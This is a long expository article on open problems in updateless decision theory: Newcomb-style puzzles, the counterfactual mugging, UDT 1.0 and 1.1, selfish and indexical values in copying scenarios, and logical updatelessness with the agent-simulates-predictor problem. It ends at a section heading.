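# Open problems in updateless decision theory: indexical values, logical updatelessness and commitment races

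## Updateless decision theory as it was first stated, 2009 to 2010

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had learned anything, even when another act looks better now. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), calculated from the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before those observations. Under more familiar theories, called updateful, an agent first revises its probabilities based on what it has seen and then chooses.

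The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He offered it as a synthesis of ideas already circulating there, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had not yet published his own related theory. According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post did not yet use the name "updateless".

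Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which both predate updateless decision theory, disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with a perfect record offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if it expected the player to take only B, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. EDT judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Taking only B is excellent evidence of a million dollars, so an EDT agent takes only B. CDT judges an act by what it causes. The player's choice can't change what is in B, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever B holds, so a CDT agent takes both and gets only $1,000. Yudkowsky (2010) pointed out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that if a CDT agent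 could bind itself before the predictor acted, it would bind itself to taking only B, because the binding would then cause the million to be there.

### The counterfactual mugging

An EDT agent does well in Newcomb's problem, so a case against both theories has to be a different one. Vladimir Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), supplied it five months before Dai's post. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and gives it $100 if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, with the sides of the coin the other way round.)

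Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged after the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is still worth nothing. A CDT agent refuses, since handing over the money causes only a loss. An EDT agent refuses too: it has already taken heads into account, and given heads, paying is evidence of nothing except being $10 poorer. Nesov closed off the easy way out by stipulating that the agent first hears of the game when the coin is already down, so that it has no chance to sign a contract or otherwise tie its hands.

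CDT and EDT agents would both commit to paying if given the chance early enough, but they stop being willing to at different times. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) describes a case in which Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because the commitment then causes the simulated agent to pay. After the scan it refuses, even if it hasn't yet heard how the coin fell. An EDT agent remains willing to commit until it hears the result, provided it regards its own choice as correlated with the simulation's. However, an agent that seriously suspects it may be the one inside the simulation has a reason to pay under either theory.

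Readers of Nesov's post split over whether paying is rational. Those who would pay argued that anyone facing an even chance of either branch should want to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the moment comes. Those who would refuse answered that the coin has already landed, the game will not repeat, and paying the $100 could only have helped in a course of events that did not happen. They disagreed about whether the probabilities from before or after the toss should govern the choice, and UDT's general answer is to use the earlier ones.

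That answer depends heavily on the prior, as another exchange in the same thread showed. One reader imagined "No-mega", who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let the prior give probability p to meeting No-mega, with a reward of $100, and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. A further commenter objected that an updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega once Omega is standing there, because that would be updating. Such an agent pays Omega only if its prior made beings like Omega sufficiently more likely than beings like No-mega.

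### One action at a time: UDT 1.0

Dai framed the problem in terms of computation, asking the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The agent has source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then any program that runs S on X, or runs code logically equivalent to S on X, will also get Y. If the physical universe is a program that contains S, then choosing Y determines the result everywhere that calculation occurs, including in Omega's prediction. The agent's output does not cause the prediction, which came first, but both result from the same calculation.

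McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out with all its parts. The agent cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, and so on, each a way the universe might be. On input X it computes, for every possible output Y,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

and returns the Y with the highest total. Here E stands for one complete set of histories, saying how each program on the list runs from start to finish, and the sum goes over all such sets. U(E) is the utility of those histories taken together. M, the "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm answered X with Y. The agent never strikes out the programs in which X fails to turn up.

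Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a more compact form for this first version, now known as UDT 1.0:

π∗(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of Eₚ( u | π∗(o) = a )

Here o is the observation the agent has made, including its memories, and A(o) is the set of actions open to it there. π∗ is the policy the agent actually has, so π∗(o) is what it does on observing o. Eₚ is the expected value under the prior p, u is utility, the vertical bar means "given that", and "argmax" picks the action a that makes the expression largest. The formula for an EDT agent would be almost the same, but with o added as a condition to the right of the bar. UDT 1.0 drops that condition, so the agent still uses the observation to identify which entry in its policy it is filling in, but doesn't use it to update the probabilities.

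In the counterfactual mugging, o is "the coin fell heads and Omega asks for $10". Given that the agent pays on observing o, the prior assigns probability 1/2 to losing $10 and 1/2 to gaining $100, for an expected gain of $45. Given that it refuses, it gets nothing in either case, so it pays.

An updateless agent still uses its evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball was red. The agent's answer after seeing a red ball has no effect in worlds where the first ball was white, because nobody there runs the calculation on that input. Those worlds add the same constant to every option, so they don't affect which option is best. The next ball is red in four ninths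 of the remaining worlds, so the agent maximises its average score by answering 4/9, as it would have by updating. The two methods differ only when something in one world depends on what the agent would do in another, and a predictor like Omega creates that dependence.

### Whole policies: UDT 1.1

In February 2010, Dai reported a fault in the first version, UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that chooses twice between a green button and a red one. An experimenter explains that the agent will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. After the first choice, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of that choice but not of the rules, tells it that this is its second choice, and has it choose again.

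Pressing green both times is best, but the agent may still press red. Let r be the probability, by its prior, that it presses red on the other occasion, and suppose its current choice gives it no evidence about the other one. Pressing green is then worth 10(1 − r) and pressing red is worth 5r, so red is better whenever r exceeds two thirds. An agent that starts with r above two thirds presses red both times, as it expected, and collects $5. This problem depends on the agent observing something different on each occasion. If the two occasions looked identical, a single entry in the policy would cover both, and the agent would press green.

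Dai had found the fault in a case where optimism does not help. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ. If copy 1 takes its own answer as evidence that copy 2 will answer the same way, both options look worthless. If it expects the opposite answer from copy 2, the options tie, and nothing prevents both copies from choosing A.

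His remedy, UDT 1.1, was to have the agent choose the entire policy at once:

π∗ = argmax over π in Π of Eₚ( u | π∗ = π )

Π is the set of all policies, and π is any one of them. In the button problem there are four policies. Pressing green on both occasions is worth $10, pressing red on both is worth $5, and pressing a different button on each is worth nothing. The agent adopts the first policy and presses green each time. The numbered copies also have four policies to compare, and the two in which they choose differently tie. The copies now break a tie between whole policies, and they break it the same way because they run the same code. If both choose "A for copy 1, B for copy 2", each receives $10.

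Dai pointed out that this repair relies on the copies having the same source code and preferences, and he suspected that the corresponding problem for agents who differ in these respects might have no solution of this kind. The repair also requires a lot of computation, because a UDT 1.1 agent works out the best response to everything it could ever observe before it uses its actual input to look up what to do. Demski and colleagues regard this as infeasible for any powerful agent, which will have to do new thinking when a situation arises.

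### Two kinds of consistency

The usual argument for UDT appeals to consistency, which covers two properties here. One is dynamic consistency, which an agent has if it carries out the plan it made. According to the wiki entry, an agent fails if, given the chance to commit early, it would ever strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. CDT and EDT agents both fail in the counterfactual mugging. An agent can also fail because of its values. If it values money in inverse proportion to the delay, it will plan to wait for $200 in a year and a week rather than take $100 in a year, but it will take the $100 when the year is nearly up.

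An agent is reflectively consistent if, when free to rewrite its values or its way of deciding, it would judge by its present ones that it should not. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's predictor is not reflectively consistent, because it would judge that it would do better as an agent that takes one box.

UDT 1.0 shows that an agent can have the first property without the second. The button-presser that expects to press red on the other occasion is an example. If asked at the outset to commit to its second answer, it would choose red, which is what it later presses, so it never departs from its plan when its answers are judged one at a time. But if it could replace its whole procedure, it would install UDT 1.1 and collect $10 instead of $5. A UDT 1.1 agent would not want to replace its procedure, almost by construction, because it already has the policy its prior ranks highest. Demski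 and colleagues later proved a theorem to this effect, assuming that outcomes depend only on how an agent behaves.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

So far the uncertainty has been about observations, such as how the coin fell or which ball comes next. An agent can also be unsure of mathematics. The definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is even, but an agent that has not done the calculation still has to guess. This is called logical uncertainty. An agent can also know all the relevant facts about the world and still not know which person or copy it is. This is called indexical uncertainty, and the standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake her on Monday only or on both Monday and Tuesday, depending on a coin, and erase her memory in between, so she cannot tell what day it is when she wakes.

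The 2009 theory handles the last of these. Awakenings that feel the same share one entry in the policy, so Beauty can choose that entry by adding up its consequences wherever it applies, without assigning a probability to today being Monday. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2010) wrote that an agent should act as though it were all of its copies at once until it learns which one it is.

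UDT had no comparable treatment of uncertainty about mathematics. Dai called this logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a subroutine that would supply reasonable beliefs. Any real subroutine of that kind will give better answers the longer it runs, and neither version of UDT specifies when the agent should stop it and use its answers.

### Why it looked like an advance

Despite that gap, one short rule seemed to solve several puzzles. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduced the theory to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility, and applied it to puzzles including Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can foresee his actions offers him a lift only if he will pay on reaching town. Staying in the desert is worth 0, rescue is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once in town, an updateful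 traveller would compare 9 with 10 and keep his money, so he never gets the lift. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so the rule selects paying.

One of AlephNeil's claims is less well supported. In a well-known argument against EDT, a gene causes people both to chew gum and to develop throat abscesses, while gum itself protects the throat, so chewing helps but is also evidence of having the gene. AlephNeil held that a UDT agent would chew (his version has smoking in place of gum), since it decides from scratch what its code should be and so discards any influence the gene had on that code. A reader who otherwise praised the summary thought this reframing looked like cheating. The objection has some merit, because both formulas above condition on the agent's choice just as EDT does. Whether the agent chews therefore depends on whether its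 prior links the choice to the gene, which the formulas don't specify.

Years later, Dai recalled that UDT had seemed more clearly an advance in its early days because it solved several problems at once. He named Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a psychological twin (where one calculation settles what both players do) and reasoning about one's own place among many observers, which had first led him towards UDT. He added that people did not yet know the open problems would stay open for so long. cousin_it had already listed five of them in November 2010, and Dai published his own list in 2023.

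Three open problems have shaped most of the later work. The first is whether an agent whose values refer to itself can approve of its own way of deciding. This is in doubt because Dai's utility function ranges over whole histories of the world and has no obvious way to represent "me". The second is whether an agent can be updateless about the results of its own calculations as well as about what it observes. The third is how to stop updateless agents from racing to commit before they have thought, since each may gain by fixing its policy before it learns what the others have done.

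## Values that refer to oneself, 2009 to 2014

In 2009, before he proposed UDT, Dai noticed a difficulty with expected utility for agents that do not know who or where they are. Expected utility relies on the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, someone prefers A to B if and only if they also prefer pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, where pA + (1 − p)C is an option that gives outcome A with probability p and outcome C otherwise. Only one of the outcomes will happen, so C should not affect whether A is better than B. The axiom lets an agent calculate an option's utility separately for each way the world might be and then add up the results, weighted by probability.

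Dai argued that the axiom fails when p is the probability of being one person rather than another. In his example, an experimenter copies a sleeping person, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The goal is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

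Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The two people are in the same position and will press the same button. If both press A, or both press B, the chance that anyone becomes immune is one half. If both press C, one of them is certain to become immune. But to each person, C looks like an even chance of receiving vaccine A or vaccine B. By the axiom, someone who is indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two, yet here the mixture is clearly better.

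Dai tried describing the outcomes both locally and globally. A local outcome, such as "vaccine A for me", has no utility of its own because its value depends on what the person in the other room receives. A global outcome, such as "vaccine A for both of us", has a definite utility but is the same whichever room one is in, so the probability of being the original does not affect the calculation.

One reader answered that the trouble extends to uncertainty of every kind, since what is best in one possible world can depend on what happens in another. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, paying on heads is worthwhile only because of what it earns on tails. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) cited research on updatelessness as a sign that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate the axiom. Readers objected that an updateless agent can satisfy independence when it compares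 whole policies. The violation appears only if one looks at a single decision inside the policy. The vaccine example supports the objection. "Both press A", "both press B" and "both press C" have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 (counting immunity for at least one person as 1), and no axiom fails. But the calculation no longer includes outcomes such as "vaccine A for me".

### What the utility function takes as input

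UDT describes outcomes in this global way. As McAllister specified it, the utility function has the type

U : H₁ × H₂ × … → ℝ,

where Hᵢ is the set of all the ways the program Pᵢ might run, and ℝ is the real numbers. The function takes one complete history for each program the agent cares about and returns a single number. Dai had allowed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that an agent's preferences about one program might not depend on what happens in the others. In that case they reduce to a probability for each program and a separate utility function for each program's history. The general form also covers preferences about combinations.

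In the formula for UDT 1.0, the agent's input X, which holds its memories and sensory data, affects the probability of each set of histories but not the utility, because the utility function U does not take X as an argument. Suppose a world contains two copies of an agent, and copy 1 receives money while copy 2 receives none. An agent that wants the money for itself would rate this history highly if it were copy 1 and poorly if it were copy 2, but U can return only one number for the history. To express the preference, U would need a second argument specifying whose point of view to take.

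The same restriction rules out a special concern for "this world". A UDT agent pays because seeing the coin land heads does not make it care more about the heads world than it did before.

Dai later clarified that a UDT agent need not value all its copies equally. Its utility function may favour one copy, provided that the function stays fixed whatever the agent observes. If the function gives copy 1 three times the weight of copy 2, then copy 2 also values copy 1 three times as much as itself, because both copies use the same function. Copies of a selfish person, by contrast, would each put themselves first.

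### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) asked what sort of decision procedure could make someone care more about himself than about others, as humans apparently do, and considered three designs.

One approach is to let utility depend on the agent's own perceptions. His model was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent needs no description of itself, because its utility depends only on what it perceives. A commenter proposed this as the obvious explanation of human selfishness, because people are connected to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pleasures and pains.

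Dai objected that an agent of this kind refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. He showed why with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin, each with probability 0.5. Once it learns that the coin has landed on the losing side, it assigns that environment a probability of 1 and refuses to pay, as a CDT or EDT agent would. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

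This argument depends more on AIXI's updating than on its concern for its own perceptions. Some readers also doubted that the verdict applies to AIXI itself. AIXI reasons about programs that generate sequences of observations, and it is unclear how anyone would explain Omega's offer to it in those terms. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain a copy of AIXI for Omega to predict. Dai's two-environment version avoids some of these difficulties by building the problem into the agent's prior.

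Another design starts from a variant of UDT that cares about everyone. Each time the agent observes something, its utility function changes so that it no longer cares about anyone who has not made the same observation. Eventually, in practice, it cares only about itself. In the counterfactual mugging, this agent begins by caring about the people in both branches, so it values a policy of paying at $45. When it sees heads, it stops caring about the version of itself that saw tails, and the $100 which that version would receive no longer counts. Its prior is unchanged, but this change in values makes paying worth 0.5 × (−$10) = −$5 and refusing worth nothing, so the agent refuses. Before the toss it would have wanted to prevent that change, so it too would rewrite itself.

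The remaining design has a fixed utility function over world histories that includes, from the agent's creation, a description detailed enough to identify the agent. This is an ordinary UDT agent whose utility function favours one individual. It has no reason to rewrite itself, and it pays in the mugging if the description covers that individual in both branches. Dai objected that the design doesn't fit humans, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. He thought people might still have acquired selfish values of this kind by starting with one of the unstable designs and then modifying themselves.

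A reader answered that evolution explains selfishness, because creatures that favour their own survival are the ones that last. Dai agreed that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, but he was asking how evolution had implemented selfishness and what that implies about what people value or ought to value.

### The copying case

One commenter doubted that the counterfactual mugging has a right answer and asked whether there was any other objection to basing utility on perceptions. Dai replied with a case that involves no predictor. An agent is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between A, 1 unit of pleasure for itself, and B, 2 units for the other copy.

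Beforehand, the agent has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it values the options at

A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

and hopes that the chooser will pick B. Once the copying is over and the chooser knows which copy it is, A is worth 1 to it and B is worth 0, so it picks A. The agent could foresee this, and would therefore want to change itself beforehand into an agent that picks B.

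The case isolates indexical values better than the mugging does. In the mugging, a refusal to pay Omega might result from updating on the coin. Here there is no coin, and the only new thing the chooser has learned is which copy it is. The original agent already expected the rest: there are two copies, one of them chooses, and the amounts are the same as before.

A fixed utility function avoids the conflict even if it is far from impartial. Suppose it gives weight w to the copy who will choose, identified by a description such as "the one in the left-hand room", and 1 − w to the other. Option A is then worth w and option B is worth 2(1 − w), so A is better if w exceeds two thirds. For any w, the original agent and both copies agree on which option is better, even when that means the chooser keeps the pleasure for itself.

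Dai's argument assumes that the agent, before the copying, cares about whichever copy it will become. An agent that cared about neither copy would have no reason to interfere with the choice. In a separate discussion, another commenter suggested that a selfish agent might prefer its future selves to follow their own selfish preferences instead of being bound by its present ones. Such an agent values its future selves' freedom as well as their pleasure, and the figures of 0.5 and 1 don't include the value of that freedom.

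### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

According to Dai, an agent that finds it has unstable selfish values can respond in three ways. It can write its present values into a fixed utility function, restore the values it had before its observations changed them, or keep both its values and its way of deciding and accept the inconsistency.

An AI whose concern narrows would freeze its present values, because it judges its own design by those values and a successor that holds them permanently would serve them best. The result depends on when it freezes them. If it does so before the copying, it gives equal weight to both future copies, and the chooser picks B. If it waits until it knows that it is the chooser, it permanently favors that copy alone and picks A. Timing matters just as much in the mugging, because an agent that freezes its values after seeing heads still refuses to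 pay.

Humans need not reason like that. Dai wrote that people judge themselves by something he called "normativity" or "philosophy", which he regarded as mysterious. A person might conclude that they should never have let observations change their values, and try to undo the change. Someone who goes back to the values they held before the copying picks B, while someone who goes back to those they held before their first observation is no longer selfish at all.

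The altruistic conclusion of that last step comes from the way Dai set up the example. He stipulated, "for concreteness", that the agent with narrowing concern starts out caring about everyone. If it had started out caring about only some people, rewinding would return it to caring about only them. It is also unclear what rewinding would mean for an agent that has only ever cared about its own perceptions, since its values never changed.

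Dai wrote that a person might keep their values because they intrinsically value having a decision theory that is not too alien. The chooser would then take 1 unit, knowing that its earlier self would have prevented this if it could. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does. Later writers have given other defences of indexical values.

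One reader tried to avoid the choice by treating "selfishness" as a goal about which the agent has incomplete information. The agent would start out unsure which person it will turn out to be and would assign a probability to each candidate. It would not want to freeze its current estimate, because it expects to improve it. Since only the agent's information about the goal changes, this appears to lead back to a fixed utility function that contains a description of the agent, as the same reader noticed.

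### Pointing at oneself

Nesov questioned the claim that humans lack a way to specify themselves. He argued that an agent does not need a description of itself if it can point to itself. He compared this to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that locates data in its files without describing the data. The number would locate something else on a computer with different files, but it still works if the whole computer is moved. Similarly, a goal could refer to "the individual located here" and pick out one person in full detail, because the goal and the person stay together.

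A related comment argued that a person's past brain state could define who they are. Memory and records of behaviour give access to that state, in principle to any level of detail. Together, these replies address Dai's worry about birth, because an infant's values could single it out without containing a description of it.

They do not deal with copying. If an experimenter duplicates Nesov's computer and then changes the files on one of the machines, the same number will locate different data on each. Likewise, each copy of a person would have a goal that refers to "the individual located here", meaning that copy. This is the situation in which the chooser takes 1 unit and denies the other copy 2. The original could prevent this by working out beforehand whom the pointer refers to and writing the answer into a fixed function. That amounts to freezing, and the agent again has to decide when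 to freeze and which future copies to include.

### Armstrong's answer

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began studying selfishness through puzzles like Sleeping Beauty. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asked which decision Beauty should make, rather than what probability she should assign. He found that the answer depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. In October 2014, he argued that "selfish" has no single definite meaning.

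His example uses a machine that creates one person if a coin lands heads and two, in separate rooms, if it lands tails. Nobody knows how the coin landed. Each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if it landed tails, and the problem is to find the highest price, £x, that a selfish person should pay.

Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to make either one. Jack doesn't care what happens in a world where he doesn't exist. For him, buying the coupon is worth

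0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 − 0.75x,

so he buys at any price below £2/3. The terms stand for tails, heads with Jack, and heads with only Roger. This was the argument of two LessWrong contributors, Beluga and lackofcheese, and it contradicted Armstrong's earlier view that selfish agents would pay at most £1/2.

Armstrong then gave a selfish argument for the lower price. Jack and Roger are identical, so Jack might regard the only person in the heads world as himself, whatever name that person has. Buying is then worth

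0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x,

and he buys only below £1/2. Armstrong compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a person's future self is whoever continues them most closely.

The two versions of Jack disagree only about the world that contains just Roger. One assigns it a constant value, and the other values it by how well Roger does. Both have consistent utility functions over whole worlds, so UDT can work with either, and both behave as selfish people do in ordinary life, where each person has a single future. Armstrong concluded that "selfish" only partly describes a utility function, that people can extend the description to strange cases in more than one way, and that arguing about which extension is correct is pointless.

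One reader thought this conclusion was premature. People who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may, when they first see a penguin, disagree about whether it is a bird, but their disagreement does not show that the question has no best answer.

Another commenter described a third version of Jack, who values only his own happiness, averaged over everyone he might currently be. Before he knows his name, he will pay at most £1/2. If he learns that he is Jack, he drops the world that contains only Roger. Tails is then twice as likely as heads, so he will pay up to £2/3. The same happens if he learns that he is Roger. He turns down a coupon at 55p even though he knows he will want it once he hears his name, whichever name it is. Armstrong replied that these preferences do not form a utility function over states of the world. This Jack averages over people, as the cautious version does, but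 he also ignores worlds where he does not exist, as the version willing to pay £2/3 does.

The reply is correct, but it shows that Armstrong's solution requires someone to have already turned the agent's selfishness into a fixed function over worlds, as in Dai's design with a built-in description. Another participant in the discussion similarly noted that converting selfish preferences into payoffs an outside observer could use may require reasoning about which person one is. Armstrong did not explain how an agent that begins with only a sense of "me" should choose among the possible functions, or when it should commit to one.

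Armstrong did agree with Dai about stability. A CDT agent that values all its future selves, but no other copies, will want its duplicates to cooperate. But if each duplicate inherits the same kind of values, the duplicates will compete, so the agent has a reason to give them different values from its own. He noted that many utility functions without indexical terms survive self-modification, while most selfish and indexical ones do not.

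Dai did not think the instability settled the matter in favour of UDT. In a later comment he said he was no longer totally sure that UDT handles the counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT is incompatible with the selfishness of ordinary people, whose copies would each care more about themselves. He thought it was hard to argue that UDT must be right until someone understood whether that selfishness is a mistake, and how to implement or correct it.

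## Why the theory seemed to require ignoring mathematical facts, 2009 to 2017

An agent can change its beliefs without observing anything, for example by calculating a distant digit of pi, and may then act differently. Under UDT, an agent already sets aside its observations when it chooses a policy. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong began asking whether the agent should also set aside the results of its calculations.

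Their test case was the counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that replaces the coin flip. Omega calculates whether some distant digit of pi is even or odd. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that cannot yet calculate the digit assigns each outcome a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, as it did with the physical coin.

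Suppose Omega now asks for the money, and the agent has gained enough computing power to check the digit. The agent finds that the digit is even. Given what it now knows, paying is worth −$10.

An updateless agent pays when the coin is physical because it still gives weight to both outcomes. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* models these outcomes as two programs that the agent cares about equally. If the coin is logical, one outcome is mathematically impossible, and an agent that finishes the calculation learns which one.

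### The successor argument

A LessWrong post of March 2012, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, gave an argument for paying anyway. It treats making a commitment as writing a successor. An AI that cannot calculate the digit must write a program P, which will face Omega in its place with as much computing power as P needs. The AI receives whatever P earns. It only has to decide whether P pays when asked, and writing a P that pays amounts to a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will take this bet. P will then pay even if the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

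An agent that would refuse after doing the calculation is therefore not reflectively consistent, because beforehand it would rather be replaced by P. The post concluded that UDT seems to need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent never revises. The agent would then have to keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds it has proved impossible.

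Dai had raised the same difficulty in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). A paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible, learns from Omega that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staples maximiser would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples maximiser now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to exchange control of their universes before they knew the digit. At that point, the exchange would have raised the paperclip maximiser's expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. Now that the paperclip maximiser knows the digit is odd, it would get no paperclips from the exchange.

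Dai asked how far an agent should take this. Should it honour the deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? He also gave a more practical version, in which two people with different goals for an AI are building it together. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know how well the AI can serve each goal. Or they can let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more.

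One commenter would have kept control of the universe, because UDT treats observations and mathematical facts differently. An agent that sees a coin land heads learns which possible world it is in, but the other worlds still count. If it learns that the digit is odd, it knows there never was a world where the digit is even, so a benefit there is worth nothing. Another participant asked what such an agent would do if Omega offered, before the agent could calculate the digit, to replace it with one that hands over control. By its own probabilities, it should accept. The commenter then admitted to no longer knowing the right decision.

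The successor argument is strongest as advice to a designer who doesn't yet know the digit. It has less force for an agent that already knows the digit and has nothing left to gain. A participant in the 2012 discussion drew this distinction between the question of what kind of AI to write and the question of what decision theory to follow oneself. He thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to the first question.

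### What Omega has to calculate

Some readers doubted that the logical version is well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, but an agent that calculates correctly would never verify that. With a physical coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "heads", but the agent calculates a digit of pi itself rather than receiving it as an input.

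If Omega instead runs the agent's program unchanged, the agent benefits from calculating the digit. It could then pay only if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10 and the agent refuses. If it is odd, Omega runs the program, sees the agent pay, and hands over $100. This policy is worth $50 on average, compared with $45 for always paying. The argument for ignoring the calculation therefore depends on Omega testing what the agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true.

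Omega could do this by replacing the part of the program that calculates the digit with the answer "even". That is manageable when one identifiable subroutine calculates the digit. If the false supposition were "1 is even", it would be much harder to say what the edited program would be, because so much of the agent's other reasoning depends on arithmetic.

Another proposal was for Omega to compare proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in ordinary logic, because a false statement implies everything. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. The shorter proof was supposed to follow the agent's own reasoning, while the longer one would involve calculating the digit and deriving a contradiction. A reader objected that some digits might have a very short proof of their parity. An agent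 might then have no way to make the right proof the shorter one, and it would lose the money for no good reason.

### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a problem in which calculation can leave an agent worse off even when nobody has to reason from a false supposition. He credited Dai and others with earlier examples based on the prisoner's dilemma. Drescher's version, "agent simulates predictor", is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about it in general terms.

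The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether box B contains $1,000,000. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might take only box B and get $1,000,000.

Being updateless about observations does not help, because the agent learned the prediction by calculation rather than observation. If its prior comes from a subroutine that runs for long enough, the prior will already include that prediction.

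*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) analyzed a formal model of the problem, which it credited to Vladimir Slepnev. The model uses two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) for the whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC can prove that PA never proves anything false. The agent searches PA proofs with no limit on their length. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

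The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends and therefore what is in box B. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that either action yields more, so the agent again takes both. This whole argument has a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds that proof and therefore leaves box B empty.

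The result changes if the two swap methods, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches PA proofs without limit. The agent can no longer trace the predictor's search, but it can prove, from the soundness of PA, that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and, assuming that ZFC is consistent, no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. The agent takes one box, and the predictor, which can trace the agent's finite search, fills the box, so the agent earns $999,000 more than it did with weaker axioms and more computing power.

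One commenter suggested that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes, since it cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter was still troubled that PA proves taking one box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. The proof of $0 works only because the box is empty, and the box is empty because the agent takes both.

### An early logical prior

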